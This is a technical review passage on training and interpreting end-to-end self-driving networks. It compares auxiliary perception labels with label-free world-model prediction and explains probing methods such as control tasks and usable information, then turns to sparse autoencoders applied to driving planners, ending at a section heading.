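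Separate heads made planning worse in Hu and colleagues' experiment but work very well in PARA-Drive. The networks have different encoders and the two teams scored them differently, so neither result refutes the other. Weng and colleagues did find serious faults in the older scoring. It did not account for the car's heading and placed obstacles on a grid of half-metre cells, so even the human drivers' recorded paths "collided" 0.38% of the time. Correcting both faults brought this to zero. The networks' scores already leave out the frames where the human paths "collided", so one can't simply subtract 0.38 from them. Still, the differences in UniAD's table are about as large as this false collision rate.

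Under the corrected scoring, removing the run-time optimiser lowered UniAD's collision rate from 0.40% to 0.16%, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues had found. Weng and colleagues observed that the optimiser often produces zigzag paths near groups of objects.

Both studies are open-loop. They compare a planned path with a recording, and the car never acts on its plan, so a mistake can't put it in a worse position two seconds later. Even a planner with no cameras can do well on this kind of test. AD-MLP works only from the car's own motion, yet its average path error was 0.56 metres, compared with 0.83 for UniAD, because most recorded driving goes straight ahead. On the 686 frames with turns or lane changes, however, AD-MLP's collision rate was 0.94% and UniAD's was 0.15%.

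*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) notes how widely the field relies on open-loop tests. *DriveTransformer* (2025) criticizes PARA-Drive for this reliance, arguing that open-loop results cannot reflect actual planning ability, and Weng and colleagues themselves name it as a limitation.

Evidence from 2026 still favours joint training. *UniTeD* (2026) compares separate perception and planning with a unified network and concludes that learning them together loses less information between the stages. Its planner uses diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a path. Using diffusion for perception too raised the planning score by a further 0.7 points. The gain is small, but it came from changing perception, not the planner.

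### Predicting features instead of maps

Labels are one way to give a network more to learn from than a path. Li, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing End-to-End Autonomous Driving with Latent World Model*, have the network predict its own future features. Their method, LAW, trains in four steps:

1. The encoder turns the current images into features zₜ, and the planner outputs a path from them.
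2. A separate network, the latent world model, takes zₜ and the planned path and predicts the features of a later frame, half a second ahead in the basic version.
3. The encoder processes the images that the car actually recorded at that later moment.
4. The loss adds the distance between the predicted and the actual later features to the path error.

The recording already contains the later frame, so no one has to label anything. Predicting that frame well requires zₜ to include information such as where a cyclist is heading, so the prediction error pushes the encoder to keep it. In principle, an encoder could make the prediction trivial by outputting the same z for every frame. The path error counteracts this, because the planner could not then tell scenes apart.

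On recorded city driving, predicting future features reduced the average path error from 0.71 to 0.61 metres. When Li and colleagues withheld the planned path from the world model, most of that gain disappeared and the error was 0.68 metres. One would expect this, because what the cameras see next depends on where the car goes. Predicting 1.5 seconds ahead worked best, with an error of 0.58 metres. At half a second, too little has changed for the network to learn much from the prediction, and at ten seconds the benefit was gone.

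Li and colleagues also used NAVSIM, a benchmark built from 120 hours of recorded driving with many of the easy stretches removed. Its Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS) combines measures of collision avoidance, staying in the drivable area, time to collision, comfort and progress. Human drivers score 94.8. Predicting future features raised the label-free planner's score from 77.5 to 84.6, just above the 84.0 scored by both TransFuser and PARA-Drive, which used map and object labels.

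The total hides a difference that matters for safety, though:

| Part of the score | LAW, no labels | PARA-Drive, with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 96.4 | 97.9 |
| Keeping enough time to collision | 88.7 | 93.0 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 95.4 | 92.4 |
| Making progress | 81.7 | 79.3 |

LAW scores better than the other network on staying on the road and making progress, but worse on both measures that involve other road users. Training on labelled objects may explain this, but the two networks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

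In closed-loop driving in CARLA, where the network's actions affect what it sees next, LAW's score rose from 67.9 to 70.1. The reported spread is more than two points either way, so the improvement could be chance. The result does show that a planner trained without perception labels can compete in closed-loop driving, since Interfuser, the best label-trained network in the comparison, scored 68.3.

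Labels still helped when Li and colleagues added them to their own method. On the recorded city driving, the version with map and motion decoders had a path error of 0.49 metres and a collision rate of 0.19%, compared with 0.61 metres and 0.30% without the decoders. When neither version was trained to predict future features, the gap in path error was 0.17 metres rather than 0.12, so that training replaced part of what the labels had provided. The 0.12 metres is an uncertain estimate of what the labels themselves contribute, because the version with labels also had a different type of encoder and trained for five times as many passes through the data.

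Papers on other label-free planners report similar results. The planner in *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) had a collision rate of 0.43% at three seconds, compared with UniAD's 0.71%, and ran 3.4 times as fast. It also beat VAD by 41 points on a closed-loop CARLA test. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, also report leading CARLA results with a single camera and few auxiliary tasks.

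*Latent-WAM* (2026) extends LAW's idea by training its network to predict the features of several future frames in sequence, along with the car's own command, speed and acceleration. Like PARA-Drive's decoders, this prediction serves only to shape the features during training.

This kind of training makes the network hard to inspect, because LAW's prediction target is another set of unnamed numbers. A large prediction error may mean that the network expected a different scene, but a person can't tell from the expected or actual features what was different. Anyone who wants a map from a label-free planner has to train a decoder for it afterwards.

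### What the labels cost

A simulator can generate labels automatically. Kargar and Kyrki recorded where every vehicle went next to get the correct futures for their decoders, and CARLA supplied TransFuser with the exact depth of every pixel. The TransFuser developers caution that real datasets often lack labels of that quality and may not have all the types that their heads need. People must draw many of the boxes and lane lines in real recordings by hand, whereas the car records its own path. A company with a large fleet can therefore collect far more driving than it can annotate, and *Latent-WAM* gives this as one reason label-based training is hard to scale.

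Decoders can also hinder the planner's training. Suppose the change to z that reduces the path error fastest is (1, 0), and the one that reduces the map error fastest is (−0.6, 0.8). With equal weights, the encoder moves z along their sum, (0.4, 0.8), so the path still improves, but at 40% of the speed it would without the map decoder. If the map error has twice the weight, the sum is (−0.2, 1.6) and the step makes the path worse. Engineers therefore have to tune each λ, and may have to retune it for a different set of decoders.

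Hu and colleagues' results show signs of such competition. When all the tasks had separate heads, the IoU for occupancy near the car was 55.9%, compared with 60.5% for a network that learned only occupancy. In the full UniAD, where the tasks exchange information, it was 62.3%. They also found that training was more stable when they trained tracking and mapping for six passes through the data before adding the other tasks.

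The problem persists in more recent networks. Adding an occupancy decoder to *UniLION* improved occupancy prediction by 2.7 points but slightly lowered object detection accuracy. Adjusting the weights automatically during training then brought small gains in detection, tracking and mapping, but apparently made occupancy prediction worse. *Divide and Merge* instead separates learning motion from learning what things are. However, Weng and colleagues found that PARA-Drive's parallel decoders were about as accurate as UniAD's, so joint training risks competition between tasks but does not always cause it.

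The last drawback is harder to measure. Each decoder pushes the encoder towards features that help predict labels people chose. PARA-Drive's map has four classes: road boundaries, lane dividers, pedestrian crossings and drivable area. If a ball rolls across the street, the cell under it is still drivable area, so the map decoder can be correct whether or not z encodes the ball. Only the path error trains the encoder to keep the ball, and only on recordings where a ball made the driver slow down. When z has little spare capacity, the map loss favours encoding a lane line's position accurately over encoding the ball.

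PARA-Drive's ablation is consistent with this kind of pull. Training with the map decoder kept the car in its lane much more reliably, but path error was slightly higher than without it (0.57 against 0.53 metres), as was the collision rate (0.20% against 0.16%). Differences this small could be noise. A larger effect on something nobody labelled, such as the ball, would not show up in these scores unless the test recordings contained it.

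## What can be read from a network after training, and what does a good score prove?

Engineers can test whether a trained network encodes the ball by fitting a probe, a small decoder, to its frozen features. This doesn't change how the car drives and takes little computing, since training adjusts only the probe's own weights. The score is hard to interpret, because a probe can score well even if the network has done nothing useful with the images, and it can also miss information that the features contain.

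### Fitting a probe to frozen features

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether z encodes the speed of the vehicle ahead. She would:

1. freeze the network and run it over recorded drives;
2. save z for every frame, together with the true speed of the vehicle ahead, taken from a radar or a simulator;
3. divide the drives into two groups and fit the probe on the first group only;
4. have the probe predict the speed in the second group, and compare its predictions with the truth.

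The simplest choice is a linear probe, which predicts ŷ = w·z + b, a weighted sum of the numbers in z plus a constant. Fitting finds the w and b with the smallest squared error. When z has thousands of numbers, some weighted sum will fit the training frames well by chance, so researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, a method called ridge regression.

The usual score for a quantity such as speed is R², which is 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared deviations from the average. If the true speeds in four test frames are 8, 10, 12 and 14 m/s, their average is 11 and the squared deviations add up to 20. If the probe predicts 9, 10, 11 and 14, its squared errors add up to 2, and R² is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. A probe that always predicts 11 gets 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score. For yes-or-no facts, the score is usually accuracy, which means little unless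 the reader also knows how often the most common answer occurs, as with the 99.99% accurate map that missed the pedestrian.

Step 3 divides the data by drive rather than by frame because neighbouring frames are so similar. At ten frames a second and 36 km/h, the car moves one metre between frames. If the engineer shuffled all the frames together before dividing them, almost every test frame would have a near-duplicate in the training set with almost the same correct answer. A probe could then use the hedge beside the road to predict the speed of the vehicle ahead, because the two appeared together in training. Holding out whole drives removes these near-duplicates. If several drives use the same street, a strict test holds out the street as well.

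### Random labels as a check

A good score on held-out drives does not show how much of the computation the probe did. If z were little more than a copy of the camera image, a large enough probe could learn to detect traffic lights itself, as any image classifier does.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe's accuracy comes from memorising labels. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, from 45 possible labels, using the vector that the language model ELMo computes for each word in a sentence. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed, so that "cat" might count as a verb wherever it appeared. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt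 and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe is barely more accurate than the linear one but memorises far better, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence that ELMo encodes grammar. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang think the first layer may make words easier to identify.

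In driving, a control task can assign random labels to places, which recur across drives as words recur in text. Suppose a set of recordings passes the same 50 junctions on many drives, and a probe reads from z whether the light ahead is red. As a control, the engineer gives each junction one random label, "red" or "green", and trains a second probe of the same kind to predict it. If a large probe gets 94% on the real lights and 91% on the random labels, its selectivity is the difference, 3 points. If a linear probe gets 90% and 58%, its selectivity is 32 points. The large probe can evidently recognise junctions and memorise a label for each. Since some lights are red on most visits, that ability alone could account for much of its 94%.

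A newer variant would suit this case better. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles the real labels among cases that share the same step position in a language model's chain of reasoning. In the driving example, the junction corresponds to the position, so the engineer would shuffle "red" and "green" among visits to the same junction. Each junction keeps its share of red lights, but the labels no longer match the visits, so any advantage the real probe has over this control must come from something other than the place. In the language models, all 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, with average margins of 0.28 and 0.26 in AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing).

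Control tasks are still in use, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as the baseline for judging a probe's accuracy. But random labels may not isolate the probe's contribution as well as Hewitt and Liang intended. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that extracts the answer by prompting the language model. The method scored 74% on random labels, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although another test suggested the opposite. The paper suggests that features can contain the information needed for the control task. If z makes junctions very easy to tell apart, even a modest probe will do well on random labels, and its low selectivity then reflects z as much as the probe.

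### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, think researchers should not handicap their probes at all. They take the purpose of probing to be an estimate of mutual information, which for a fact Y and features Z is

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the fact before seeing z, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the light is red half the time, H(Y) is 1 bit. Nobody can compute H(Y | Z) directly, but a probe's average cross-entropy can never be lower than it, apart from sampling error, so subtracting the cross-entropy from H(Y) gives a lower bound on the information in z. If a linear probe has a cross-entropy of 0.4 bits, z holds at least 0.6 bits about the light. If a larger probe gets down to 0.1 bits, z holds at least 0.9. Both bounds are correct,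 and the second is closer to the real value, so on this account one should always choose the most accurate probe. Whether the probe "learned the task" also doesn't matter, because it can only learn to use what z contains.

Pimentel and colleagues themselves point out an awkward consequence of this. Processing an input can't add information about the world, and it loses none if different inputs always produce different outputs. A language model's vectors therefore hold exactly as much information about grammar as its input sentence. By the same reasoning, if no two camera images produce an identical z, then z holds all the information the images contain about the traffic light. This would be true even of an untrained network with random weights, so we could learn only about the images from a perfect probe, not about the network.

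One alternative is to measure how much more information a probe can extract from the features than from a simpler baseline. For the language model BERT, the baseline was fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence. BERT's vectors were more informative about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages, and by less than 9%. In Turkish they appeared to hold 4% less information than the baseline, which is impossible in theory and shows that even carefully tuned probes fall short of the ideal.

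Baselines like this matter a great deal in driving. Vehicles in a queue move at similar speeds, so the car's own speed predicts the speed of the vehicle ahead well. A stationary car is often at a red light. If one probe predicts from z whether the light is red with 90% accuracy, and a second probe reaches 85% using only the car's speed, only the five-point difference suggests that the network detects the traffic light.

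### Information that a given decoder can use

Pimentel and colleagues concede that many researchers really want to know how easily information can be extracted, and that they have not defined this. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition. One first chooses a family V of permitted decoders, such as all linear ones. H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest average cross-entropy that any decoder in V can reach when given z, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without z. The usable information is the difference:

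I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z).

If V contains every possible decoder, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear decoders with a fixed, bell-shaped error, it equals R² multiplied by the variance of Y. The R² of a linear probe therefore measures usable information for that family of decoders.

A small example shows how far usable information can differ from information in the ordinary sense. Suppose z consists of two numbers, each independently equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the light is red exactly when they have the same sign. Neither number alone helps predict the light. The best linear probe, which can only weight and add the numbers, gives "red" a probability of 50% in every case, so the usable information is 0 bits. A probe that can multiply the two numbers is always right and extracts the full 1 bit. If the network's next layer computes the product,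 a linear probe on that layer also extracts 1 bit. The layer adds no information in the ordinary sense, but it makes the existing information usable by a simpler decoder.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues compare a driving network's processing of pixels to decrypting a message. Encrypted text holds the same information as the plain text, but an ordinary reader can use only the plain text. On this view, the network's layers turn pixels into something a simple planner can use, and a linear probe measures how far that conversion has progressed.

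Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu, Zhao and colleagues prove a bound on the error that typically shrinks with the square root of the number of samples and is looser for more complex families. The proof assumes independent samples, but frames from the same drive are not independent. For a fact that stays the same throughout a drive, such as rain, 10,000 frames from 20 drives are closer to 20 independent samples than to 10,000.

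The right probe size depends largely on what the engineer wants to find out. To check whether the encoder has lost all information about a cyclist, she needs the strongest probe she can train, because a weak one can miss information that is there. To check whether the planner could easily use that information, she should use a probe about as powerful as the planner's next few layers. No probe score can establish whether the planner does use it. Reporting both a linear and a nonlinear probe, each next to a control and a simple baseline, takes little extra work and covers both purposes.

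Two refinements make these choices less arbitrary. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts the bits needed to transmit the correct labels to someone who already has the features. A probe that has to memorise a lot needs a longer message, so the method does not depend on tuning the probe's size first. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes usable information about a target beyond what another variable provides. Using the car's own speed as that variable formalises the traffic-light comparison.

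### Probing a model that writes traffic scenarios

*Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner, 2026) gives a detailed recent example of probing in this field. The probed network generates lane changes by other vehicles for testing driver-assistance systems. It learned from about 44,600 manoeuvres recorded on German motorways. Its encoder compresses each manoeuvre into a z of ten numbers, and a second part turns z back into a trajectory of 100 time steps. Because the network does not drive, the results do not directly show how a driving policy represents traffic, but they illustrate nearly every problem above.

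Mammen and colleagues probed z for twelve physical quantities, with a ridge regression and with a small nonlinear network of 64 hidden units. Five of the results were:

| Quantity | Linear R² | Nonlinear R² |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at the start | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Sideways position at the end | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Change in speed | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Time before the lane change begins | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Time after the lane change ends | 0.11 | 0.66 |

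The nonlinear probe recovers a good part of the timing from z, though the linear probe alone would have suggested that z hardly encodes it. As a control, Mammen and colleagues ran the same procedure on random vectors and got R² values of about zero. This rules out overfitting alone as the explanation for the scores. But random vectors contain nothing to decode, so the control cannot show whether z encodes timing directly or the nonlinear probe computes it from other information in z.

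The labels also partly explain the low scores. The durations and accelerations treated as correct come from a simple model that divides each manoeuvre into three phases, each with constant acceleration. This model fits the recorded speeds poorly, with an R² between −0.18 and 0.33 depending on the type of manoeuvre. A probe may therefore fail to predict these values because they barely correspond to anything in the recorded traffic.

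Principal component analysis, a standard method of linear compression, is a more demanding baseline. For each quantity, Mammen and colleagues looked for the single number that predicted it best. For starting position, the network's best number had an R² of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the best principal component. For the change in speed, the network's best number had an R² of 0.50, compared with 0.77. So training made some quantities easier to find on a single axis than principal component analysis did, and others harder. Even the information about starting position is spread across more than one of the network's numbers, since all ten together predict it with an R² of 0.95.

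Mammen and colleagues then fitted linear probes to each layer of the part that turns z back into a trajectory. For starting speed, R² was 0.98 after the first layer, fell below zero in one middle layer, and was back at 0.97 in the next. Each layer computes only from the one before, so the middle layer must still have contained the information about starting speed. They conclude that it holds this information in a form that linear probes cannot recover.

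Another of their results makes this doubtful. A linear probe for the whole trajectory had an R² of at least 0.99 in every layer, including that one. The starting speed is the first speed value in the trajectory, so the trajectory probe already contains a linear probe for it. Mammen and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater freedom that 300 outputs give the trajectory probe. But each output of a linear probe has its own weights, so the other outputs don't help it. More likely, either the trajectory probe has a large error at the start that barely affects its overall R², or the fit of the single-value probe failed in a layer with thousands of numbers. If the fit failed, the low score reflects the fitting procedure and doesn't show that the layer lacks the starting speed.

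The tests on z also shuffled individual manoeuvres, so manoeuvres from one recording could appear in both the training and test sets. Mammen and colleagues did test the generator itself with whole recordings held out. Its error in telling manoeuvre types apart stayed at about 1%, but its reconstruction error rose from 0.02 to 0.18 for vehicles leaving the lane to the left and fell for two other types. The R² values may well remain high when whole recordings are held out, but the shuffled split does not establish this.

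### Probing networks that drive

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies linear probes to driving policies, some trained to imitate recorded driving and others trained by reinforcement learning. The probes decode information about surrounding vehicles from the networks' features, using an earlier and a later layer for the imitation policies, and a probe on the raw inputs serves as the baseline. The features learned by reinforcement learning encoded other vehicles more strongly, particularly what they were about to do. The results also suggest that earlier layers retain more information about surrounding vehicles than later ones.

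The paper interprets the falling linear score as a sign that later layers gradually discard this information, probably in favour of the car's own plan. That is plausible, since a planner about to output a path no longer needs the position of every vehicle. But the score would also fall if the later layer kept the information in a form that is harder to read linearly. A stronger probe on that layer could help tell the two explanations apart.

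A probe can also be trained to predict future events. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) trains one to predict serious driving failures from the frozen features of three networks, UniAD, VAD and DriveTransformer. The probe computes a linear risk score for each road user, for the map elements and for the car itself. It then combines the scores by averaging their exponentials and taking the logarithm, so one dangerous vehicle can produce a high overall score even in heavy traffic. For example, three harmless vehicles with a score of 0 and one dangerous vehicle with a score of 4 give a result of 2.7, while a plain average would give 1.

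On DriveTransformer, the probe predicted failures within two seconds with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.72 for a monitor that uses temporal consistency. So these features contain usable warning signs of failure, but they need not contain anything like a concept of danger, because a weighted sum of gap and closing speed would also predict many crashes.

In *Self-Supervised Interpretable End-to-End Learning via Latent Functional Modularity*, Seong and Shim (2024) probed a network called MoNet for what the car is doing. MoNet steers a one-tenth-scale car through indoor corridors. One part encodes the camera image and a rough map, a second computes a vector called the latent decision, and a third turns both outputs into steering and throttle. During training, an extra loss makes the latent decisions similar for frames that the first part encodes similarly, and dissimilar for the rest. No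 one labels the frames as "turning left" or "avoiding an obstacle" at this stage.

After training, the researchers collected latent decisions from known situations and fitted a linear classifier with four classes: going straight, turning left, turning right and avoiding a collision. The classifier outputs a raw score f for each class. A calibration step converts each score into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(Ef + F)), with E and F fitted to labelled examples so that the probabilities match how often each class is correct. The researchers then computed the entropy of the four probabilities to measure uncertainty. If one class has 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.24 bits. If "straight" and "left" have 50% each, it is 1 bit, and the maximum for four classes is 2 bits. In a recorded run, the entropy rose above 1.0 whenever the car had to change its behaviour, for instance when approaching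 a junction or an obstacle.

The latent decisions are much more readable when the network is trained with the extra loss. Without it, they did not separate the tasks at all, even though adding it barely changed how well the network imitated the human driver. Two networks can evidently drive about equally well in training yet differ greatly in what a linear probe can read from them.

Seong and Shim began with five classes but reduced them to four by merging driving straight along a corridor with driving straight across a junction, because the decisions for the two looked much alike. The merger makes sense for a display, but it also makes the classifier's task easier. The entropy measures the classifier's uncertainty about which of the four labels applies, not the network's uncertainty about what to do. If the car meets something outside the four classes, such as a door swinging open, the classifier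 can still assign one of them a high probability, and the entropy will be low.

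## Can latent features be separated into concepts without labels?

A probe can find only concepts that someone chose in advance, such as the four driving situations in Seong and Shim's classifier. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of concepts, because it learns its own dictionary of patterns from z. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels, and notes that the set may be incomplete.

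In driving networks, the method finds some patterns that people recognise, such as following another car or turning left. But many other entries have no clear meaning, and knowing when an entry is active is a poor guide to how it affects the path.

### Rewriting z as a few active entries

The driving network stays frozen. For each z, the autoencoder goes through three steps:

1. It computes a score for every entry in its dictionary, as a weighted sum of the numbers in z.
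2. It keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, along with any negative ones. The results are the entries' activations, s.
3. It rebuilds z. Each entry has a direction, which is a vector as long as z. The autoencoder multiplies each direction by the entry's activation and adds up the products.

In symbols, s = TopK(W_enc·z + b) and ẑ = W_dec·s, where the columns of W_dec are the directions. Training adjusts both sets of weights to lower the squared distance ‖z − ẑ‖² over many frames.

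Suppose z has only two numbers, but the network uses them to encode three things: a car ahead along (1, 0), a red light along (0, 1) and a pedestrian at the kerb along (0.6, 0.8). In one frame, z = (1.3, 1.6). Both numbers are high, so someone reading them one at a time would infer a car and a red light. An autoencoder that has learned the three directions can score each by its dot product with z, giving 1.3, 1.6 and 2.06. If k is 1, only the pedestrian entry stays active. The rebuilt vector is 2.06 · (0.6, 0.8) = (1.24, 1.65), with a squared error of only 0.006.

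However, a frame with a car ahead, a red light and no pedestrian could produce the same z, and the method would still activate the pedestrian entry. The method assumes that only a few of the network's concepts are present at any moment, which is reasonable on an empty motorway but less so at a busy junction.

The limit on active entries also pushes training toward meaningful directions. Without it, an autoencoder with enough entries could rebuild z perfectly just by copying it. Rotating z scrambled the single numbers in the earlier braking example, but it does no harm here, because if the weights and directions rotate with z, every activation and the error stay the same.

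Instead of fixing k, some sparse autoencoders penalise the sum of the activations during training. Taş and Wagner (2024) use this version in *Words in Motion* and caution that a badly scaled penalty can suppress important entries. Fixing k can also leave entries dead. An entry that never gets into the top k contributes nothing to ẑ, so the reconstruction error never changes it.

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, revive dead entries by adding a loss term that rewards higher scores for inactive entries, until some of them get into the top k. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, train the dead entries to rebuild z − ẑ, the part of z that the active entries missed. They count an entry as dead after 500 consecutive training steps without activation, and give the error in rebuilding z − ẑ a weight of 1/32.

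### Putting names to the entries

Training produces a numbered list of directions. Researchers usually name a direction by finding the recorded frames in which its activation is highest and looking for what they have in common.

Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues tried this on a small version of Wayformer in *Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?* (2025). Wayformer uses a map and everyone's past positions to predict where one road user will go, so it is not an end-to-end driving network. Their autoencoder had 49,152 entries, of which 26,999 were ever active. They named entries by eye, with mixed results. The frames that most strongly activated entry 7828 showed cars turning slightly right to follow their lane. Entry 21952 might stand for dense traffic. Entry 23899 was active in only one scenario, which suggests that the autoencoder had memorised that scenario.

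In all the top frames for entry 6958, the vehicle turned left. Motzkus and colleagues checked the entry's name by raising its activation in randomly chosen scenes, and the predicted paths shifted strongly to the left. This is better evidence than the matching frames, because an entry could be active during left turns without influencing the prediction.

For the end-to-end planners GTRS and iPad, Motzkus and Bernhard combine several ways of naming entries. They group entries that tend to be active in the same frames, and find clusters for intersections and lane markings, for following other traffic and for straight roads. Several entries respond to a car ahead but differ in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour, so "car ahead" describes them as a group but is too coarse a name for any one of them.

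They also trace the score of a chosen path back through a single entry to the camera pixels to produce a heat map of the regions that mattered. These maps can mislead, because an entry may encode the lighting or the weather, which has no particular place in the image. In GTRS, the layers that process the image also tend to produce a strong signal in the centre that can hide the real one. Motzkus and Bernhard conclude that naming every entry is generally not feasible.

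The researchers' most useful finding about iPad did not require labeling its latent features. They removed one input at a time and watched which latent entries changed. Removing the rear camera changed none of them, and there was no measurable gradient from the output back to that camera, so iPad apparently learned to drive without it. A decoded map of the road might well have looked fine without revealing this.

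### Varying one number, or spreading out the feature maps

In *Exploring Latent Pathways*, Bairouk, Maras and colleagues (2024) tried to make the latent numbers themselves readable. Their variational autoencoder compresses a camera image into 32 latent numbers, and a control network of 19 neurons turns these into a steering command. The encoder outputs a mean and an uncertainty σ for each latent number. Training reduces errors in the rebuilt image and in the steering, and keeps the latent numbers close to a standard bell curve.

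To find out what one number in the latent vector encodes, Bairouk and colleagues decode the vector twice, once with that number raised by 2σ and once with it lowered by 2σ. A separate image-labelling network identifies what lies in the regions that differ most between the two images, such as road edges or vehicles. They also pass both altered vectors to the control network to see how much the steering changes. But σ is the encoder's uncertainty about that number in that image, so when the uncertainty is small, the test barely changes the number and may understate its influence on the steering.

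The average test error was 4.67, compared with 3.22 for the same kind of control network with an ordinary image encoder. Bairouk and colleagues attribute the difference to the focus on interpretability. This is hard to confirm because the errors varied by almost four points across the ten test segments. The comparison was also open-loop.

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn add a term to the driving network's training loss that encourages it to separate its features without labels. The network's image encoder outputs a stack of feature maps, each a grid of values showing where in the image one pattern occurs. They rescale each map so that its values sum to one, then weight it by how active it is overall. At every position, they take the highest value across all the maps, and the added term rewards a large total of these values. Two equally active maps that each put nearly all their weight on the same position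 give a total of about 1, while putting it on different positions gives about 2. Training therefore encourages the maps to be active in different parts of the image.

This raised the driving score in CARLA from 53.1 to 61.9 on one set of test routes, although the car ran more stop signs (0.14 per kilometre, up from 0.09). The highlighted parts of the image covered about 30% of the area of labelled road users and traffic lights, up from less than 10%. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn take this as evidence that the maps had become more interpretable. But the share of the highlighted area that fell on these objects stayed at 1% to 2%, which suggests that the highlighted area grew about as fast as the coverage. That is odd for a method meant to localise features. A heat map also shows only where the network responds, so the viewer must guess what it is responding to. Networks with a layer of labelled concepts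 avoid this guesswork but require labels.

### Explained variance and driving scores in GTRS

Two teams have fitted sparse autoencoders to end-to-end planners. Motzkus and Bernhard, who published first, in July 2026, knew of no other method that finds concepts in the latent features of such networks. Gagvani and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that, to their knowledge, they were the first to apply these techniques to end-to-end driving, and did not cite the July paper. Both teams had precedents in the Wayformer study and in work by Taş and Wagner, who in 2024 used sparse autoencoders on networks that forecast the motion of road users. For example, Taş and Wagner computed the direction from low to high speed and used the autoencoder to refine it. After refinement, adding more of the direction changed the forecasts more evenly.

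GTRS scores many candidate paths and picks the best. It computes one feature vector z for each candidate, and separate scoring heads use this vector to predict how the path will do on criteria such as collisions, traffic rules and progress. Motzkus and Bernhard place the autoencoder just before these heads, which then receive the reconstructed vector ẑ instead of z. If the reconstruction were perfect, the car would pick the same path in every scene as it does without the autoencoder.

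They measure the reconstruction by explained variance, 1 − Var(z − ẑ)/Var(z), which works like the R² of a probe that has to predict all of z. They measure the driving by EPDMS, an extended version of the PDMS, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The original network scores 0.524. These are the results for five autoencoders of the kind described above:

| Entries in the dictionary | Active at once (k) | Explained variance (%) | EPDMS |
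|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 96.5 | 0.485 |
| 128 | 32 | 98.1 | 0.418 |
| 256 | 64 | 99.5 | 0.497 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 99.0 | 0.510 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 99.2 | 0.552 |

A bad reconstruction ruins the driving. When another type of autoencoder explained only 87.3% of the variance, the driving score fell to 0.151. But among the good reconstructions in the table, explained variance barely predicts the score. The best reconstruction, at 99.5%, scores lower than the original network and both autoencoders with 1,024 entries. The one at 98.1% has the lowest score in this group, well below the one at 96.5%.

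Explained variance weights each direction in z by how much it varies, but the planner may depend heavily on a direction that varies little. For example, suppose z has two independent numbers, with variances of 99 and 1, and the planner uses only the second to decide between left and right. An autoencoder that rebuilds the first perfectly and always outputs the average for the second explains 99% of the variance but loses everything the planner needs for the decision. GTRS also picks one path from many candidates, some of which presumably have nearly equal scores, so a small error in z can change which path it picks.

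The score of 0.552 is odd, because the network drove better on a slightly inaccurate reconstruction of its features than on the originals. Perhaps the autoencoder dropped something that had made the scoring heads less accurate. The gain could also be luck, since each row appears to come from a single training run and Motzkus and Bernhard give no measure of spread. Either way, the score can rise 0.028 above the original network's without anyone identifying or removing a faulty concept.

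The rest of the analysis used the autoencoder with 256 entries rather than the one that drove best. Its entries tracked the car's speed, acceleration and route command more closely, with an average best correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.76. In the larger dictionary, this information was spread over more entries. This criterion is reasonable because the true values are known, but speed and route command are inputs to the network, and an autoencoder can isolate them and still fail to separate pedestrians from parked vans.

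The dictionary is also small. Motzkus and Bernhard recommend applying the method to a vector of moderate size, such as 256 numbers. If the vector in GTRS has that size, the dictionary has only as many entries as z has numbers. The autoencoder then cannot give each feature its own entry if the network has stored more features than that in superposition. They kept the dictionary small because the recordings contain a limited number of scenarios, and a larger dictionary could start to memorise them.

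### Tracing entries to the scores, and removing three

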